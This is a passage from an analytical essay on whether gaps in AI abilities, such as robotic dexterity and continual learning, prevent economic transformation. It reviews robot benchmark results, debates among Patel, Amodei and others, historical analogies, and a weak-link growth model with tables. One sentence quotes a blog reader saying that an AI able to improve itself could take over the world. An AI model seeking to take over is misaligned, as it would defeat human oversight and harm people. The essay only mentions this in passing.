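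The arithmetic is right, and the implied waking time of 11 hours a day is plausible. The weakest input is the data rate of the optic nerve. In early 2024 LeCun assumed a rate ten times higher, which gave a total of about 10^15 bytes. The lower rate agrees better with *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006), which estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 million bytes a second for both eyes.

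Bytes are a poor measure of how much anyone learns, though. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while text is a compressed record of what people found worth writing down. People born blind also acquire common sense. Video isn't scarce either, since users upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube in about half an hour. The comparison between visual data and text is best read as an argument that current methods extract too little from visual data, which is the problem LeCun's JEPA is supposed to solve.

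Robotics companies have begun to test whether more footage helps. LiberAI's robot model, Liber-0, learned from over 2.2 million hours of recorded human activity, about 140 times the waking hours of the child in LeCun's example. In a controlled comparison, LiberAI (2026) found that 10,000 hours of recordings from hand-tracking gloves were more useful than 2 million hours of web video. If that result holds up elsewhere, the connection between seeing and acting matters far more than the amount of video. The result supports Li's and LeCun's view that text is not enough, but suggests that adding video alone would not be enough either.

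### Robots in late 2026

Most industrial robots don't face this problem because, as Epoch AI notes, the large majority follow scripted routines or have a person controlling them remotely. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots worldwide in 2025, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports. Whether robots can do unscripted work is still an open question.

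The main approach is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on web images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots. Four tests show how these and closely related systems perform as conditions become less familiar.

*H-VLA* (2026) trained a two-armed robot on 50 demonstrations each of picking up two bottles, passing a bottle from hand to hand and lifting a pot. The researchers then moved the objects to new positions, and finally changed the scene or the objects. *LM-X* (2026) covers seven tasks on four kinds of robot that were rare or absent in the model's general training. The model received some practice data for each task, then attempted it 20 times. LiberAI asked GPT-6 to propose 60 tasks and gave its robot no demonstrations of any of them.

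In the fourth test, the American company Figure had its humanoid robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules. Figure had trained the robot on the three chores elsewhere, with different objects, and did not adjust it between homes. The robot had to finish the whole chore to succeed, with up to a minute for each of 13 to 15 toys and three minutes for each towel. An attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

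| Test | What was unfamiliar | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| H-VLA | Little | 93% |
| H-VLA | Positions of objects | 83% |
| H-VLA | Scene or objects | 66% |
| LM-X | Type of robot, mostly | 73.5% |
| Helix 2.5 | Homes and objects | 56% |
| Liber-0 | The tasks themselves | 36% |

Only the three H-VLA rows are directly comparable, because the other tests used different tasks. They confirm the warning in *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) that a high score on familiar tasks does not show that a robot can handle new ones. On the same robot, the older model π0 fell from 83% to 31% when the objects moved. Liber-0's average covers a wide range of scores, from 63.5% on picking something up and putting it down to 10.5% on the hardest group, which included long tasks.

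Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Levi, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure also trained an identical network on the same chores without first showing it the company's large collection of video of people's everyday activities, and that version succeeded about 9% of the time. Most of the success therefore came from general experience of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures are the company's own and that no outside reviewer has checked them. Even if they are right, a household would want a success rate far above 56%. If a robot had a 56% chance of completing each of three chores, and the chances were independent, it would finish all three only 18% of the time.

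Knowledge from the web can partly replace physical practice. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's robot tried to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task the developers had collected no demonstrations of. It completed only part of the job when given one command, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. The developers found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in their data, and think the rest of its knowledge came from other robots' data and from web images and text. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*, a researcher recalls that half an hour spent improving the instructions raised success from 5% to 95%. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the same model folded T-shirts with 80% success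 on a type of robot for which it had no folding data. Experienced human operators controlling that robot for the first time did about as well.

Language models can also control robots by writing code. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine of them direct a simulated humanoid through ten tasks, with a separate program keeping it upright. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine got full marks for walking through a cluttered warehouse. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and they racked only five dishes in total in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall. The main difficulty was grasping, and the successful runs at shelving boxes all relied on squeezing the box between the robot's palms. The same generation of models writes software and proves theorems,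 so these results are a current example of Moravec's paradox.

Some of the difficulty comes from the connection between the model and the robot. In an experiment with real robot arms, the group Robocurve let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Astra then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five in ten, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, compared with a few seconds for a person.

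Sony's table-tennis robot Ace is the strongest evidence that machines can match human speed and skill. In April 2025 it beat three of five elite players but lost both of its matches against professionals, Science Japan reports. Between February and April 2026 it won matches against seven of eight professionals, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Outside umpires officiated its matches against four of the eight, two women and two men. Ace won every match against the women, Miyuu Kihara, who is ranked 26th, and the Olympic medallist Miu Hirano. It won half its matches against one of the men and a third of its matches against the other. Hirano guessed that Ace would rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

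Ace learned its rallies by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which Sony corrected with data from real matches. The network that chooses its strokes has about 4.5 million weights, far fewer than most language models. The year's improvement came from a larger network, better simulated physics and faster motors, and required no new theory of intelligence. Table tennis suits this method because engineers can write down the equations governing the ball, table and racket, and every point has a clear winner. Nobody has a comparable simulator for a stranger's kitchen. Ace is therefore evidence against the idea that machines cannot have physical skill, but little evidence on whether one machine can have many skills in places it has never seen.

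Paying customers mostly get robots that fall between these extremes. Market Business News describes a ten-month pilot in 2025 in which a Figure robot placed over 90,000 metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours of operation, or one every 50 seconds. BMW put up extra safety barriers for it. The company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot and will let owners book a person to supervise unfamiliar chores remotely.

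### How much paid work is physical

The more work there is that needs hands, the more the practical claim matters. Of the 22 broad occupational groups the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses to classify employees, ten are mainly physical: transport and moving goods, food service, production, healthcare support, construction, repair, cleaning and grounds work, protective services, personal care and farming. In the May 2023 survey, these groups made up about 44% of jobs but only about 30% of wages, because most of the jobs pay less than average. The survey leaves out the self-employed and most farm workers, so the true shares are somewhat higher.

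A stricter test is whether a job needs any physical presence. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used surveys of working conditions to estimate that 37% of American jobs, which pay 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. The other 63%, which pay 54% of wages, need some physical presence, though often only for part of the day. Nurses, teachers and shop managers account for much of the gap between the two tests' estimates. The share of jobs that need physical presence is larger in poorer countries, and about a quarter of the world's workers are in farming.

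One way to meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is for AI to do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs or more than half of wages. By these estimates, software without robots would pass the wage threshold if it could do every mainly non-physical job in America, since those jobs account for about 70% of wages. It would fall just short if it could do only the jobs that need no physical presence at all, which account for 46%. A critic whose forecast rests on physical work therefore has to argue for the second way of counting, or show that other tasks depend on physical work so much that leaving it undone holds back everything else.

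The practical claim still depends on the premise that the deficit will persist. Ace took a year to go from losing to professionals to beating most of those it met, but that was in a single game. Helix's 56% and Liber-0's 36% are first results under their conditions, so nobody yet knows how fast such scores rise. The last few percentage points of reliability may take longer to gain than the first fifty.

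## Whether the economy needs the missing ability

A robot's failures in strangers' kitchens would hold back the economy only if transformation depended on such work. The necessity premise makes that link, and people assert it in three strengths:

- Any large effect: without X, AI will change the economy little.
- Whole workers: without X, AI cannot take over an entire job.
- Last tasks: without X, a few tasks will stay with people after AI has taken over nearly everything else.

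Suppose a firm employs ten accountants and AI lacks some ability X. If all their work needs X, AI saves them a few hours a month. If AI can do 70% of each accountant's hours but nobody's whole job, the firm cannot replace any one accountant with AI, but three people could do the remaining work, provided the firm can divide it among them and has no more work than before. If only the last tasks need X, one accountant might be enough to sign the accounts and handle the unusual cases.

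Even if AI can't do the job of any of a firm's ten accountants, the firm may soon employ only three. Or, if accounts become cheaper, it might sell more of them and keep everyone. In a forecast about their own job published by Epoch AI, one writer gave even odds that by mid-2028 AI would do one of the job's tasks well enough to be used, but still did not expect to lose the job by early 2029.

Critics shift between these stronger and weaker claims. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) makes the whole-worker claim that nobody can automate even a single job by building a fixed set of skills into a model. He went further in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, where he doubted that the world would change hugely unless AI could learn on the job. Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, told Patel in another interview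 that he was predicting when AI could do "literally everything" that people do remotely. Even if that takes thirty years, enormous changes could come long before then.

A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked why anyone should care if AI is ten years from mastering a few odd tasks when it outperforms people at the rest. Another replied that an AI that needs people to teach it new tasks could automate 90% of intellectual work but could not improve itself and take over the world. The second reader gave a reason to care about the remaining tasks when judging the danger from AI, but accepted that AI could have most of its economic effect without mastering them.

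### If progress had stopped in mid-2025

Bricken made his claim about stalled progress in a 2025 interview with Patel, alongside Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic researcher. Douglas predicted that a "drop-in white collar worker", a system that a firm could use in place of an office employee, would very probably exist within two years and almost certainly within five. Fortune (2025) omitted the hyphen in "drop-in" and reported that he foresaw a "drop in white-collar workers", which turned a forecast about AI capabilities into one about job losses.

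Bricken then supposed that progress stalled completely and models never became generally intelligent. He argued that developers could still collect examples of each office task and train models on them, even if they had to "hand spoon" every task to the model, because the wages at stake are so large. Douglas agreed that existing training methods would be enough, given the right data.

Patel was replying to this when he estimated that under a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because he thought more data could not make up for the lack of continual learning. In the same Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he rejected the common view that existing systems would transform the economy more than the internet did even if all progress stopped.

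Even so, a job loss anywhere near Patel's ceiling would be large. Mainly non-physical occupations accounted for about 56% of American jobs in the May 2023 survey, so a quarter of those jobs would be about 14% of all jobs. The 2007–09 recession eliminated about 6%. Even a 14% loss, though, would fall far short of Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagreed with Patel about transformation. He argued that if models stayed at roughly their mid-2025 level, people would gradually build around what the models could do and stop trying to fit them into jobs designed for humans. He also compared the hundred-odd hours Patel had spent on his tools with what society invests in a worker. An American doctor, for example, needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency. Firms have little reason to invest that much in a model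 while better ones keep arriving, but it would become worthwhile if progress stalled.

Mowshowitz also suggested ways around Patel's complaints. Patel could give the model a curated set of his earlier rewrites at the start of every session. A programmer could write the reason for an optimisation into the code, where the model would see it before undoing the change. The essayist Rohit Krishnan asked whether transformation needs humanlike labour, or whether firms could change their workflows enough to profit from the labour that models already provide.

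Some support exists for the idea that firms were not getting all they could from existing models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts significant gains in usefulness from fairly simple improvements in scaffolding. But that judgement comes from software, where results are easy to check. Because progress did not stop, nobody can observe which forecast was right, and the performance of later models does not test either one.

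### Amodei's case against necessity

In the February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei when AI could replace his video editors. Amodei thought a sufficiently capable system could do the job by looking at earlier interviews, the history of edits and listeners' reactions online, and by asking Patel and his staff questions. He didn't think it would need to learn as an employee does.

Amodei relied on two kinds of learning that models already have. Broad training gives them more knowledge of most subjects than any one person has, and in-context learning is a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of learning on the job. He thought the two might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he was more confident that they would bring in trillions of dollars of revenue. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two,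 so his forecast did not assume that AI would lack it.

Revenue in the trillions would refute the claim that AI needs continual learning to have any large effect, but it would not by itself be transformative. Patel puts the world's wages at over $50 trillion a year, so $2 trillion would be less than 4% of that, although customers usually gain more than they pay. Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Amodei expected far more revenue with less continual learning.

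Amodei's best example was programming. He said few Anthropic engineers complain that Claude hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programmers have an external memory in the codebase, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it meant a model could read in one session what a new employee might spend six months learning. Both accept that reading can replace learning on the job when someone has written down the knowledge a job requires, but they disagree about how many jobs meet that condition.

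The amount of material matters too. If an employee took in 30,000 tokens of relevant text each working day, a million-token context window would hold about 33 days of it, and six months would need nearly four million tokens. Patel pointed out that windows had hardly grown in two years and that users report worse results from very long ones. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He said performance can suffer when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones.

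The same month, Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that continual learning might not be needed, and suggested that leaving it out might be one way to make AI systems safe. An agent with fixed weights stays the same after its developers test it. If governments or companies left the ability out for that reason, it could stay missing long after researchers knew how to supply it. Amodei's company sells models with fixed weights, so he has an interest in such models being sufficient.

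### Many copies and training for single tasks

Greenblatt noted that developers can partly make up for slow learning by copying each lesson to every user. The supply of copies is unlikely to be the constraint, since the computing capacity companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, according to Epoch AI in October 2026. Douglas thought that copies could have an enormous effect if they pooled what they learned on the job, even if each learned a thousand times less efficiently than a person.

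Pooling examples can make up for slow learning when many firms do a task in the same way. If a person learns the task from ten examples and a model needs 10,000, then 10,000 firms need to supply only one each. But a single employer with its own way of doing things can't supply 10,000. One Astral Codex Ten reader described managing a model that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person, and estimated that the manager might have to correct it 200 times before it changed its behaviour.

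Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Patel observes that the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in office work, so comparing a model with the median worker overstates what it can add. A thousand copies of a model that performs like an average analyst may never produce an idea that an outstanding analyst would have had.

Bricken proposes training a model for one particular task so that it does not need to learn on the job. Patel's December 2025 essay gives the main objection by describing a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook image classification problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel answered that it would not pay to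 build a training pipeline for how one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task.

Both sides can be right, because they have different numbers of workers in mind. Training for a task pays off if it costs less than the wages it saves before the task changes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the biologist spends two hours a week on slides at $50 an hour, or about $5,000 a year. A $20,000 training pipeline would take four years to pay for itself, and the laboratory might change its staining method before then. If 100,000 people spent two hours a week on an identical task at the same wage, their time would cost $500 million a year, and even a $20 million data set would pay for itself in about two weeks.

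The slides may not be the hardest case for Bricken. The laboratory could save a few dozen labelled images and show them to a model each time, and training would cost less if an AI could run it, as Greenblatt suggested. Patel's argument is stronger when he says that a worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement and context, and that these vary from person to person and day to day.

Some of that context is local knowledge that could be written down, even if nobody has done so, such as which client always pays late. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, such as an editor's sense that a joke has gone on too long. Better records help much more with local knowledge. A model would have to learn tacit knowledge from examples and corrections, and then retain it.

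### Rebuilding the work around the machine

The classic example of redesigning work around a new technology is the electric motor. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882. In factories of the time, a single steam engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners had to arrange the machines to suit the shafts, and the shafts kept turning even if only one machine was in use.

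Early adopters of electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread over one floor, with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) found that electric motors provided under 5% of the power for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, more than half by about 1920 and 78% by 1929. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David linked the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to this change.

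The example supports Krishnan, because factories got far more out of motors once owners stopped treating them as replacement steam engines. But the change took about forty years, because owners were slow to abandon buildings that still worked and utilities took time to offer cheap power. A critic could therefore accept that firms will eventually reorganise around AI's deficits and still be right that they won't do so by 2032.

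AI might spread faster than motors did. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argues that a general AI could manage its own adoption by doing the work of an IT department and a security team and planning the training of human staff. Regulation would then be the main source of delay. However, this argument assumes that the AI can already do this work. An AI that cannot learn how a particular office runs would struggle to reorganise it.

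Patel instead attributes slow adoption mainly to what the models cannot do. He thinks firms would find a humanlike AI easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Amodei replied that large firms are slower than start-ups to adopt even Claude Code, which any developer can start using, because lawyers, security staff and several layers of managers have to approve it. He thought trillions in revenue might take a year or two to follow a "country of geniuses", and perhaps as many as five.

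These positions conflict less than they seem to. A system with every human ability could fit into existing jobs, while one with a large deficit needs those jobs to be reorganized around it. The forty-year history of the factory motor is therefore a better guide to how fast a limited AI would spread than to how fast a humanlike one would.

### People who supply the missing part

An employer can also get the missing ability from a person. A scientist could choose the experiments and let an agent analyse the data, which would suit the agents that handled formal inference well but stopped experimenting too soon. An editor could keep the final say over a model's drafts.

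In an extreme version that Bricken described, AI learns to do all office work while robots lag behind, and people might wear earphones and cameras and carry out an AI's instructions as "human meat robots". Douglas thought such a period might last about a decade. He blamed the lag on the lack of recorded human movement to train robots on, and expected robotics to progress as fast as software engineering once the data existed. Patel suggested that the average person's wages might be higher in such a world, because people would supply physical work, the one thing that cheap AI labour needed.

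The number of available people limits this workaround, since AI cannot raise output indefinitely if every product still needs some human time. The supply of people with the right judgement may also shrink. Patel's editors acquired their judgement by doing the routine work, so if a model takes over that work, new editors may have no way to acquire the judgement that the model lacks. A firm could rely on its experienced staff for years before noticing the shortage.

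### Letting AI do the research first

AI could also transform the economy without first learning to do most jobs. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research. The improved systems speed up further research, and the resulting superintelligence works out, for example, how to build robots that perform as well as people. The article notes that most economists who study AI leave this possibility out.

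If automated researchers could supply the missing ability, the economy could need it without its current absence blocking transformation. The critic then has to argue that AI research itself requires the ability, as Patel does. He compares the plan to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume, and finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that researchers have worked on for most of a century.

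Patel's objection has some force, because researchers spend months learning from experiments that fail. But it isn't decisive, because researchers don't always need the ability they are trying to build. Programmers who could never have beaten a chess grandmaster wrote programs that did. AI research also suits automation better than many jobs do. Programs can score many of its experiments, one good idea can make up for many bad ones, and AI companies have records of their own work to train on.

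Erdil and Matthew Barnett challenge the route in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimate that private research and development added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and public research about as much again. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year over the same period, so research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth, while more equipment per worker accounts for around half. They also note that the country spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work.

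The historical share does not show what would happen if research became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. That might at least double America's growth rate, which would meet the looser definitions of transformative AI but not the threshold of 30% a year.

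Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI research could speed itself up for long. Researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments, and in recent years AI software efficiency and the computing power used for experiments have each grown three- to fourfold annually. If neither input can easily replace the other, extra thinking will soon achieve little without more chips. For comparison, they cite an estimate of how easily machines can replace workers in American manufacturing, which puts the elasticity of substitution at 0.7. A value below 1 means that a shortage of one input increasingly holds back the other. If the value for AI research were also 0.7, they say, progress from software alone would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of that value.

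Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of the 14 tasks that an official American survey lists for medical scientists, and for just one of the five most important. The other eight tasks involve handling samples, using equipment, directing studies and keeping long projects coherent. Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time AI can do all that, it will already have automated many routine jobs. On this view, automating research still requires most of the abilities that critics say AI lacks.

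Medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers, however, because training a neural network doesn't involve physical tasks such as preparing tissue samples. The argument is much weaker for research done entirely on computers, although that still requires judgement over long projects. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

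## How much growth is possible while some tasks stay undone

What the ten-accountant firm gained from AI depended on how much of the accountants' work needed the missing ability. Economists can make a similar calculation for a whole economy, which makes the necessity premise a matter of degree. A critic then has to say what share of the economy's tasks needs X, and how much a shortage of that work would hold back everything else.

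### Weak links

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch because cold had stiffened an O-ring, a rubber ring that sealed a joint in one of its boosters. The economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) takes its name from that part and presents a model in which one bad step can ruin a product. A product that passes through ten workers keeps about 90% of its value if each worker preserves 99% of it, but only about 35% if each preserves 90%.

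In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an economy where machines take over more and more tasks, but the tasks left to people can hold back growth. Growth could still explode if machines took over everything, including research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones uses computers to illustrate how the remaining tasks limit the gains. A desktop machine has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

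The task model treats production as a long list of tasks, all of which the economy needs. Firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, but they can't easily make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, s, measures how easily they can. If the price of one task rises by 1% relative to another, firms use about s% less of it relative to the other. When s is zero, production follows a fixed recipe, and the scarcest task limits output. When s is one or more, no task is essential.

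### The formula

Let y be the amount of a task that workers or machines complete, and Y the economy's total output. With equally weighted tasks and s between 0 and 1, the model is:

Y = [average of y^(−(1−s)/s) over all tasks]^(−s/(1−s))

At s = 0.5, 1/Y is the average of 1/y, the same rule that gives the average speed of a journey with legs of equal length. Speeding up the fast legs helps little because most of the time is spent on the slow ones.

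Suppose that at first every task has the same number of workers and y = 1, so Y = 1. AI then makes a share a of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks y is infinite, and because the power is negative, their terms fall to zero. The workers who used to do them spread evenly over the remaining tasks, a share 1 − a of the total. Each remaining task now has 1/(1−a) times as many workers, and so 1/(1−a) times the output. Putting this into the model gives:

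Y = (1/(1−a))^(s/(1−s)) × 1/(1−a) = (1−a)^(−1/(1−s))

In the middle expression, the part with the power s/(1−s) is the gain from having fewer weak links. The factor 1/(1−a) is the gain from moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks. On the journey, if half the legs take no time, the average speed doubles. If the freed workers then double the speed on the other legs, the journey is four times as fast.

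The result is a ceiling, because no real system does its tasks for nothing. The table shows how many times larger output could become.

| Share of tasks AI does (a) | s near 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |

### Comparing the ceiling with the thresholds

A doubling spread over ten years adds about 7% a year to growth, and a fourfold rise adds about 15%. The next table shows the share of tasks AI would have to take over within ten years to reach each of three thresholds for transformative AI, ignoring growth from other sources. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts productivity growth in American private business since 1950 at 1.2% a year. The 6% row is five times that rate, which corresponds to the upper end of the three-to-five-times threshold that Brynjolfsson,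 Korinek and Agrawal use.

| Yearly growth for ten years | Total rise | s near 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.8 times | 44% | 33% | 25% |
| 15% | 4 times | 75% | 62% | 50% |
| 30% | 14 times | 93% | 84% | 73% |

Subtracting these shares from 100% gives the share of tasks that must need X before a lack of X prevents transformation. With s at 0.3, a critic who defines transformation as growth of 30% a year has to show that more than 16% of tasks need X, and the threshold rises to 67% if the critic means growth of 6% a year. Lacking an ability needed for half of all tasks would still allow a very large change, though not 30% growth, while lacking one needed for 90% of tasks would limit the gain to one or two percentage points a year. As a rough example, if AI did only the jobs that people can do entirely from home, which account for 46% of American wages, output could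 still rise to about 2.4 times its current level at s = 0.3.

The formula also implies that if machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, growth from this source is about x/(1−s). Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the economy's tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At s = 0.3 this gives growth of about 2.5% a year, close to the 2.3% that Jones and Tonetti calculate for their measure of labour productivity. For 15% growth, AI would have to take over about 10% of the remaining tasks every year, and for 30% growth about 18%.

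The historical estimate is rough. The researchers, who call their measurement "heroic", asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and judge when firms had automated each. The estimate leaves almost no growth to be explained by people getting better at their work or by any other source. That could be a real finding or a sign that the shares or the value of s are wrong. But the strongest historical support for weak links comes from a related result, that better machines helped in the past mostly because firms used them for more tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while the machines improved as they did, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

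### Which share a critic has to estimate

Counting tasks is harder than the tables suggest. The model assumes a firm can hand one task to AI and leave the next to a person. Patel's objection, that being able to do the separate tasks in a job isn't enough to hold the job, is partly a claim that the tasks are bundled together. If an editor has to reread everything a model drafts, drafting takes less human work but still takes some.

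Suppose AI does half of all tasks but people have to spend a tenth of the original time checking its work. With workers allocated optimally, output rises 2.3 times at s = 0.5, compared with four times if no checking were needed. At s = 0.3 it rises 2.1 times, compared with 2.7. A modest amount of supervision can remove much of the gain even when AI can do the tasks. Critics therefore have a better argument here if they point to unreliability than if they claim that AI can't do the tasks at all.

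A system that lacks X might still help people with the tasks it can't do alone. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as substitutes within a task, though in practice people often work with machines. In the formula, if AI made people 20% faster at every remaining task, the ceiling would rise by 20%.

### The last few tasks

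A small set of tasks may always need people without this affecting any forecast for this decade. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of tasks are like this, AI can raise output enormously by taking over the other 95%, but growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Nearly all spending goes to the work that machines can't do, an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease.

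They simulated how long it would take for that limit to matter. When machines improve as they have in the private economy since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The simulated path is practically the same for 75 years whether people keep 3% of the tasks forever or machines eventually take all of them.

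If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the model passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, so the last few tasks matter within a few decades. No economy can have infinite income, so this result is best read as a sign that the model breaks down when nothing is scarce.

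Jones and Tonetti's simulated figures aren't settled. Output in 2060 was 19% above trend in an earlier draft and is 13% above trend in the March 2026 version, which they still mark as preliminary. Growth rises slowly in both drafts. In the Conversable Economist post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay also expects total growth to look modest for a decade or two, while accepting that AI will advance rapidly.

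Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario he found in the paper. He attributes the difference to automation arriving earlier than Jones is willing to consider. The formula shows how people who all accept weak links can disagree this way, since they can agree about s and still differ over how many tasks AI will take over by a given year. Critics who name a missing ability are making a claim about that number of tasks.

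Weak links also limit benefits more than harms. Jones warns that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can be very damaging, for example if someone used a powerful AI to hack the financial system. A deficit that keeps growth below every threshold would not prevent such an attack.

### How large is s?

The estimate of s matters a great deal because the ceiling on output rises steeply with s. If AI does half of all tasks, output can rise to at most 2.7 times its original level at s = 0.3, four times at s = 0.5, ten times at s = 0.7 and about a thousand times at s = 0.9.

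Economists have mostly estimated how easily firms replace workers with machines as wages and the cost of machines change, which differs slightly from s. Among the studies that Jones and Tonetti cite, Sebastian Gechert and his colleagues argue for an average of 0.3 in a 2022 literature review, Alwyn Young finds 0.4–0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5–0.7. Some of this replacement comes from firms moving whole tasks from workers to machines, which s leaves out, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits and choose 0.3.

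Korinek and colleagues, who include Charles Jones, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. They take it from a study by Anders Humlum that compared three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that other estimates based on occupations go above one. At one or above, the formula has no ceiling, and making a single task free would allow unlimited output. That is hard to believe, because people would still need food and housing however cheap software became.

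The history of computing also suggests that s is below one. If tasks could easily replace one another, firms would spend a growing share of their money on whatever had become cheap. But Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. A value between 0.3 and 0.5 is therefore a reasonable basis for a forecast. It becomes less reliable as the share of automated tasks grows, because every estimate comes from ordinary changes in prices, and nobody has observed an economy in which half the tasks became almost free. In such an economy, s would rise if buyers found new ways to do without the expensive tasks, but they might not find any.

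### Workers, capital and demand

The ceiling on output depends largely on displaced workers moving to the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half of all tasks and none of these workers move, output at s = 0.5 doubles instead of quadrupling. At s = 0.3 it rises by 35%, and as s approaches zero the gain disappears, because the tasks that limit output have no more workers than before.

This explains why some published estimates are much smaller than the figures in the tables. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise American output by about 2% at s = 0.5, since software makes up only about 2% of the economy. They also find a gain of just 18% at s = 0.3 if AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what workers earn and a third of the economy. Both calculations hold the output of every other task fixed. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining human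 tasks, doubling the labour on them, the gain from free cognitive work would be about 48%. If the machines and buildings used for other tasks could be reallocated as freely as the workers, the gain would be 78%, which is the formula's result for a third of all tasks.

Programmers need time to retrain as electricians, though. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. AI performs about 30% of the work that people did before, which could at most double output under the formula, but GDP is only 32% higher than it would have been without AI. The gain is smaller partly because of unemployment and partly because AI cuts the cost of each task it does by only about 55%. Capital also has to expand to replace the workers, and investors supply more of it only at a higher return. Growth still reaches 15% in 2030, so an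 economy can pass a growth threshold for a year even though the total change is well short of an industrial revolution.

Some inputs can't expand much at any price. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Putting twice as many people on the same farmland doesn't double the harvest, so freed workers may add less to the remaining tasks than the formula implies.

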